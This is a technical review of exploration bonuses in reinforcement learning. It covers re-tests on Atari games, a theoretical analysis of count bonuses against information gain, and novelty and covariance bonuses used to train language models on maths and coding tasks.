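| | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| *Freeway* | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
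| *Pitfall!* | −5 | −7 | −11 | −2 | −36 | −16 |
| *Private Eye* | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| *Solaris* | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Games with a higher score than ε-greedy | – | 18 | 24 | 25 | 22 | 44 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonuses scored 3.6 to 6.7 times as high as ε-greedy. In the other hard games, no bonus beat ε-greedy by more than about 1%, apart from *Pitfall!*, where no method scored above zero. Across all 60 games, each bonus beat ε-greedy in fewer than half. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest a general benefit. NoisyNets, the lowest-scoring alternative to ε-greedy in *Montezuma's Revenge*, beat ε-greedy in 44 of the 60 games.

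Ali Taïga and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. First, tuning on such a hard game might have made the bonuses too strong for easier ones. Retuning CTS and RND on five other games raised CTS's lead over ε-greedy in *Seaquest* from 120% to 140%, but neither bonus improved on easy games outside the tuning set. Second, the agents might have needed more data. With a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

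The re-test may still underestimate how well bonuses work. It left out mixed Monte Carlo updates, which Ostrovski and colleagues found the PixelCNN bonus needed in the hardest games, and several techniques from the original RND agent. Results also depend on the learning algorithm. In *James Bond*, RND lowered PPO's score but raised Rainbow's average from 722 to 840.

### Why one game misled the field

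Researchers had ranked bonuses by their published scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but each new bonus tended to come with a better learning algorithm or more training. Bellemare and colleagues' CTS agent scored 3,439 after 100 million frames. With the Rainbow learning algorithm, the same kind of bonus scored 5,119 after the same number of frames. The original RND agent scored 8,152, but it trained for nearly 2 billion frames. When both bonuses used the same learning algorithm and amount of training, RND scored only 3% higher than CTS.

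Better learning algorithms also made other games easier. In the 2017 tests of surprise bonuses, only six of ten runs without a bonus found a reward in *Freeway*, while all ten runs with the bonus did. Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration later matched every bonus on that game. A game's reputation for being hard to explore may therefore be out of date.

*Montezuma's Revenge* also suits novelty bonuses unusually well. Its map never changes, and entering a new room changes the image a lot and usually brings the agent closer to the next reward. In a game where new images have little to do with the score, the same bonus distracts the agent from scoring.

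### How far newer studies meet the criticism

Researchers now more often compare bonuses using the same agent. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and Li, 2024) puts eight intrinsic rewards into one code library because differences in implementation were holding back research. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* compares agents given one of two episodic bonuses with an agent given none.

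Few studies have compared bonuses with simple exploration across many games. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* presents VBE as a replacement for ε-greedy, but its Atari comparison has no ε-greedy agent. It also uses the same bonus scale for every method, which may suit some better than others. Hou and colleagues tested LPM on six Atari games with and without noise, plus *Montezuma's Revenge*, but they list only other intrinsic rewards as baselines. Neither study can show whether a bonus is worth adding across the full set of games.

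Agents can also learn to explore without a bonus. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) train an agent to maximise the best result of several tries instead of the average. If one action is best in three of four possible worlds and another in the fourth, an agent with two tries does better by sometimes choosing each. On miniature Atari games, this method beat PPO with a bonus for random behaviour, and it was competitive with a tuned version of that agent on Craftax, a larger survival game.

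### What a count bonus rewards

The tests so far check whether an agent gets the right bonus and uses it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, a paper from October 2026, examines whether an agent that maximised its bonus perfectly would learn as much as it could.

The paper's main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets the machine to one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays blank. In play mode, it doesn't reveal this, but the display shows digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates them, in which the digit depends on the button it presses and the colour is random. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

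Inspecting is the better way to explore. An agent that inspected could use its records and the known rule to simulate everything it would have seen in play mode. If it had played instead, it couldn't recover the missing answer, because the alarm may still ring after any period of silence. In the worst case, its guess would be wrong half the time.

The count bonus in the example is 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times the same observation has already occurred in the run. After inspecting, the agent almost always sees the blank observation, one of four possible observations. Over 100 steps its bonuses add up to at most 20.4, while an agent that plays and keeps pressing one button gets about 30. The paper proves that for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. Over an unlimited run, the total is infinite for every policy, so the bonus favours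 neither choice.

Other objectives behave differently. In the table's second example, the agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time.

| What earns the reward | Alarm | Four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rare observations (64 steps or more) | Skips inspection | – |
| Surprising observations (discounted) | Skips inspection | – |
| Control over later observations (discounted) | Skips inspection | – |
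| Size of each change in belief (discounted, γ at least 0.9) | Inspects | Learns three bits |
| Information gain (discounted) | Inspects | Learns all four |
| Information gain (undiscounted total) | No preference | Learns all four |

Rewarding the size of belief changes fails in the four-bit example because several small changes can add up to more than one large one. If the size is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three bits one at a time earns 1 for each, or 3 in total. Information gain ranks the choices correctly, giving 4 bits and 3 bits respectively. If there are finitely many possible worlds, each with nonzero prior probability, the paper proves that total information gain is always higher for a policy that explores strictly better. The undiscounted total fails in the alarm example because the alarm has infinitely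 many possible delays.

These results describe an agent that maximises perfectly. One that is still learning might inspect on some attempts before it settles on playing, and its training data would then contain the answer. The count result covers only counts of raw observations within a single run, so it does not show that every count bonus fails.

It does show that counting observations rewards variety whether or not the variety is informative. The first and fourth tests could miss this fault, because the bonus follows the counts exactly and the playing agent sees more distinct observations than the inspecting one. Only the noise test checks for it directly. Counting features that predict the agent's actions, as E3B does, would not fix it, because the digit on the display reveals which button the agent pressed. Ensemble disagreement should do better, since models that have learned the display's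 rule predict the same probabilities, so the agent gets no bonus for continuing to watch.

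## Count and covariance bonuses for language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, training them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known answers. The model writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the only reward comes when the program checks the final answer.

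The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of solutions to each question, often eight. Each solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

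Researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves every question 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. GRPO tends to move a model from the first pattern towards the second, so pass@1 rises while pass@k for large k can fall below its value before GRPO training. An exploration bonus could counteract this by rewarding solutions that differ from the usual ones.

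Counting is especially hard for language models because two long solutions are almost never identical. A model's hidden states (its internal activations at each token) could serve as features, but they have thousands of dimensions. With 4,000, the covariance matrix has 16 million entries, and a group of eight solutions covers at most eight of the 4,000 directions. Researchers have therefore tried counting several different things.

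### Final answers

Song and colleagues count final answers, which recur even though whole solutions do not. When a solution ends in an answer that the model has given to that question N times during training, they add c·min(1, 1/√N) to the solution's advantage, with c = 0.1 or 0.2. Mathematically equivalent answers share a count. They apply the bonus to the reasoning tokens but not to the final answer's tokens, so the model does not learn to earn it by writing an unusual number after its normal reasoning.

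The bonus helped models solve more of the training questions, but it did not reliably help on new ones. Song and colleagues suggest that the 1/√N rule is wrong for this task. The rule estimates the error in an average of noisy results, whereas a checker gives the same verdict on an answer every time. One attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong, yet the answer still earns half of the original bonus after four attempts.

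They fix this by subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three appearances and a negative one after its fourth. They note that subtracting a constant does not change the direction of training on average, so the gain must come from something else, such as less noisy updates or an extra rule that removes the bonus when the whole group is correct.

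They also tested a penalty that counts repeated answers only within the current group and ignores earlier groups. If five of eight solutions give the same answer, each of the five loses c·4/8. The table shows the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs and four maths tests. The easy training set had 7,500 questions and the medium one had 3,840.

| Bonus | Llama-3.1-8B, easy: pass@1 | pass@32 | Qwen-2.5-7B, medium: pass@1 | pass@32 |
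|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count | 23.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Count minus a constant | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repetition in the group | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The improvements are small, and none of the bonuses stopped the model's answers from narrowing. Qwen's pass@32 peaked at 62.7% without a bonus and at 64.2% with the count minus a constant as the bonus, then fell about five points in both cases by the end of training.

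A harder experiment trained Llama on 996 questions that it had never solved in 512 attempts. Llama solved more questions with either the count minus a constant or the repetition penalty than with GRPO, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve its performance on the test questions.

Counting answers also has a theoretical limit. Song and colleagues analyse a bandit problem with K lines of reasoning that lead to only m different answers. Regret can still grow with K unless learning about one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer. If it carries over fully, regret is of order √(mT log T).

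### Reasoning texts

*Count Counts* estimates how familiar each point in a solution is. Its method, MERCI, passes every solution through a second copy of the language model with a Coin Flip Network attached. This network, the regression-based counter from Lobel and colleagues, estimates 1/N from the hidden state at each token.

MERCI adds up these estimates before taking the square root, because the variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. For 100 tokens with an estimate of 1 each, this gives 10, whereas adding the square roots would give 100. The derivation assumes that each token has its own uncertain reward. But in these tasks the reward is always zero until the end, so the result measures the novelty of the text more than uncertainty about the score. The final formula also divides the sum by the solution's length, so that length alone doesn't increase the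 bonus.

Three filters decide which tokens count towards the bonus in maths problems.

1. MERCI keeps the 30% of tokens in each solution with the highest estimates.
2. It discards isolated tokens and keeps only runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes text that has nothing to do with the task, such as repetition, or computer code when the model has no means of running it.

MERCI then compares the solutions within a group and gives a bonus only to those with above-average novelty. The bonus can increase a positive advantage by at most half and cancel at most half of a negative one. If the advantage is zero, the cap is also zero, so the model still learns nothing from a question that the whole group got wrong.

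In the paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on maths with GRPO and with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table gives success rates in percent. For the averages over six tests, k ranges from 8 to 256 depending on the test.

| | GRPO | GRPO with MERCI | DAPO | DAPO with MERCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests, single attempt | 40.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| Six tests, pass@k | 65.2 | 67.4 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
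| AIME 2025, single attempt | 11.2 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| AIME 2025, pass@256 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |

AIME, a US school competition, has 30 problems a year, so the rise from 50% to 60% amounts to three more problems.

The paper also reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained to write database queries. On a test set from a different source than the training data, MERCI raised GRPO's accuracy with one answer per question from 74.7% to 78.0%. It raised pass@16 from 82.9% to 85.6%, but the model scored 94.6% before this training, so most of the loss from training remained.

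The filters matter as much as the counts. Without the third filter, the average single-attempt score in maths fell to 38.9%, below GRPO without any bonus. Anyone who uses this method on a new task therefore has to anticipate what irrelevant text the model might produce that would earn a novelty bonus.

### Embeddings of whole solutions

*CDE* reports an attempt to count whole solutions, each represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. The researchers considered that inverting the covariance matrix at this size would take too much computation, so they used SimHash to give each embedding a hash code and counted the codes instead. Most solutions landed in the same or neighbouring hash cells, so the counts differed little.

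Neither problem rules out the approach. Compressing the features with a random projection first can make the matrix much smaller. SimHash tends to give similar codes to vectors that share a large common component, but the researchers could remove that component by subtracting the average vector first.

*CDE* replaces counting with two other signals. The first, a perplexity bonus, is the average of −log p over the solution's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave each token. A correct solution gains more if it was unlikely, and a wrong one loses more if it was likely. *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward. Unlike a count, the bonus keeps no record of earlier solutions, so text that still has a low probability under the model earns a bonus however often it has appeared.

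The second signal, used with PPO, is the disagreement between several value estimates. PPO trains a network to predict the final reward from a partial solution. *CDE* gives this network up to 16 output heads, trains each on a random subset of the data, and uses the standard deviation of their predictions as the bonus. The paper proves that in a linear MDP this standard deviation can be a consistent estimator of the elliptical bonus. The random subsets seem to matter little in practice, since training all heads on all the data gave almost the same scores.

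With Qwen3-4B-Base, the perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average single-attempt score on four maths tests from 48.2% to 50.6%, and its pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. A bonus based on disagreement between 4 or 16 heads raised PPO's average from 46.5% to about 48.5%, but with 4 heads, pass@16 on AIME 2024 was slightly lower than without the bonus. When the perplexity bonus's weight stayed constant, GRPO's average was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high early in training and then cut it abruptly.

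### Hidden states and the elliptical bonus

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) showed in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that a covariance bonus is practical to compute. They average the last layer's hidden states over all tokens of a solution, compress the result with a random projection, and subtract the average over all solutions to the same question to get a vector φ. The bonus is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, the square of the elliptical bonus.

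The first tests used the method without any training, to choose which solutions to check. The model writes thousands of solutions to a question, 6,400 in most tests. The method picks one at random, then repeatedly picks the solution with the largest φᵀΛ⁻¹φ and updates Λ after each pick. With 512 dimensions, each update takes well under a million multiplications.

For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the number of checks needed to find a correct solution by more than 50% on two maths tests, a programming test and a number puzzle. It tended to help strong models most and sometimes made weak ones, such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, worse. It also failed when the model sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent solutions then look novel without being more likely to be right.

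The method reduces the number of checks but not the computation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool. It is therefore most useful where checking is expensive. In a test on protein sequences, which used a structure-prediction program in place of laboratory work, it needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible protein, compared with 240 for random choice.

For training, Tuyls and colleagues add 0.01·φᵀΛ⁻¹φ to the reward, where Λ now includes the solution itself, so φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is never more than 1. They take the features from the original model, which does not change during training, and compress them to 32 dimensions, or 128 for AIME. They reset Λ for every group, much as E3B does for every episode, so the bonus does not depend on what the model wrote in earlier groups.

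With so few solutions, the bonus depends heavily on λ. Eight vectors span at most seven dimensions once their average is subtracted. If they span all seven and λ is close to zero, every solution gets the same score of 7/8, however similar some of them are. If λ is very large, the score is roughly the squared distance from the group's average, divided by λ. Between these extremes, λ determines how different two solutions must be to count as different, so implementers should choose it relative to the typical length of φ.

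With Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the bonus mainly improved success over many attempts. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus reached the same score at pass@80 as GRPO did at pass@256. On all three maths tests, GRPO fell below the original model at large k, while the model trained with the bonus matched or exceeded the original. At small k, the bonus sometimes slightly reduced accuracy. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long, mostly because of an extra pass through the original model.

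Tuyls and colleagues give no bonus when all the solutions in a group are wrong, because giving one hurt performance. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. If the rewards in a group differ only by bonuses of at most 0.01, the division scales those differences up to advantages as large as those between right and wrong solutions. Song and colleagues avoid this by adding their bonus after the division.

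### A separate model that explores

A maths reward does not measure damage to a model's other abilities. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added an RND bonus on hidden states to the reward of DAPO. They gave the bonus only to correct solutions, because training was unstable when novel nonsense also received it. The models scored slightly lower in maths than models trained with DAPO alone. On tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following, they scored lower than the models they had started from. These drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum expect they could be larger in longer training runs.

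Their own method, ExpDis, trains two copies of the model.

1. The explorer trains for 200 steps with the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps its correct solutions that finish within the length limit and contain no repetition loops. From these it takes the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, learns to reproduce these solutions.
4. The student then trains for 100 steps with the ordinary reward and no bonus.

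The full version splits the same number of steps across several explorers and rounds, and each round starts from the previous round's student. The table gives averages over five maths tests, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@64 after it.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
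| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

ExpDis improved both kinds of success for all three models without harming their other abilities. Both the filter and the student's own training were necessary. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-1.7B, leaving out either one gave a pass@1 of 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%, while the complete method reached 52.8%.

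The choice of bonus mattered less. With one round and the same model, RND averaged 48.9%, an elliptical bonus 48.1%, and a bonus for distance from recent solutions 47.4%. The published tables do not include an explorer trained without a bonus, so some of the gain could come from filtering the model's own solutions and retraining on them, which can help on its own.

### What carries over from games

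Several lessons from game-playing agents still apply to language models. A covariance matrix stays valid when its features come from a frozen network, and a bonus that fades works better than a constant one. A language model that writes pointless code to get a novelty bonus resembles the MiniHack agents that triggered one useless message after another.

The bonus's original purpose carries over less well to language models. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it guides the agent before any reward has been found. The training bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, the explorer's bonus in ExpDis and MERCI's bonus are all zero when every solution in a group is wrong, so they cannot directly lead a model to its first correct solution to a question. They encourage variety on questions that the model already solves some of the time, and any benefit on questions it has not yet solved has to come from generalisation.

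A game-playing agent needs one good policy, but people who sample many solutions from a language model also want the finished model to vary its attempts. A count over all of training doesn't guarantee this, because a model could collect the bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group. Comparing solutions within a group does reward varied attempts, and in this respect it is like an episodic bonus.

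Developers can also train for pass@k directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) argues that count bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward. Its method, MaxPO, gives a correct solution more credit when the other solutions in its group are wrong, because the group would have failed without it. On five maths tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MaxPO improved average pass@256 by 5.2% over an earlier method with the same aim. The paper also compares MaxPO with GRPO and an entropy bonus, but none of these comparisons shows whether it beats a count or covariance bonus.

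### New wording and new methods

A solution can express a familiar argument in new words. Punjwani and Goldblum measured variety of both wording and method on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-1.7B. Variety of wording is the number of distinct four-token sequences in the solutions divided by the total number of such sequences. For variety of method, they grouped the solutions using a model trained to judge whether two solutions take the same approach, then divided the number of groups by the number of solutions. The last column repeats the average pass@1 over five tests.

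| | Variety of wording | Variety of method | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.308 | 0.096 | 45.6% |
| DAPO with the bonus | 0.342 | – | 45.1% |
| ExpDis, one round | 0.357 | 0.120 | 48.9% |
| ExpDis, full version | 0.339 | 0.143 | 51.8% |

Adding the bonus to DAPO made the wording more varied and the model slightly less accurate. Compared with one round of ExpDis, the full version produced less varied wording, more varied methods and higher accuracy. Variety of wording is therefore a poor target, although the evidence about methods relies on another model to classify approaches as the same or different.

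A strong bonus can also add variety by producing more wrong answers. With the bonus weight at 2, the explorer averaged 23.6 different final answers per AIME problem, compared with 8.5 for DAPO. Each problem has only one correct answer, so the extra ones were all wrong. The student trained on that explorer's filtered solutions had less varied wording and fewer distinct answers than the original model.

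Tuyls and colleagues used the original model to measure how probable the trained models' solutions were. It assigned lower probabilities to solutions from the model trained with their bonus than to its own, but on MATH, a set of competition problems, it assigned higher probabilities to solutions from the model trained with GRPO. The bonus therefore moved the model away from its usual text, but the model may not have found new ways to solve problems, because an unusual phrasing of a standard proof would also get a low probability.
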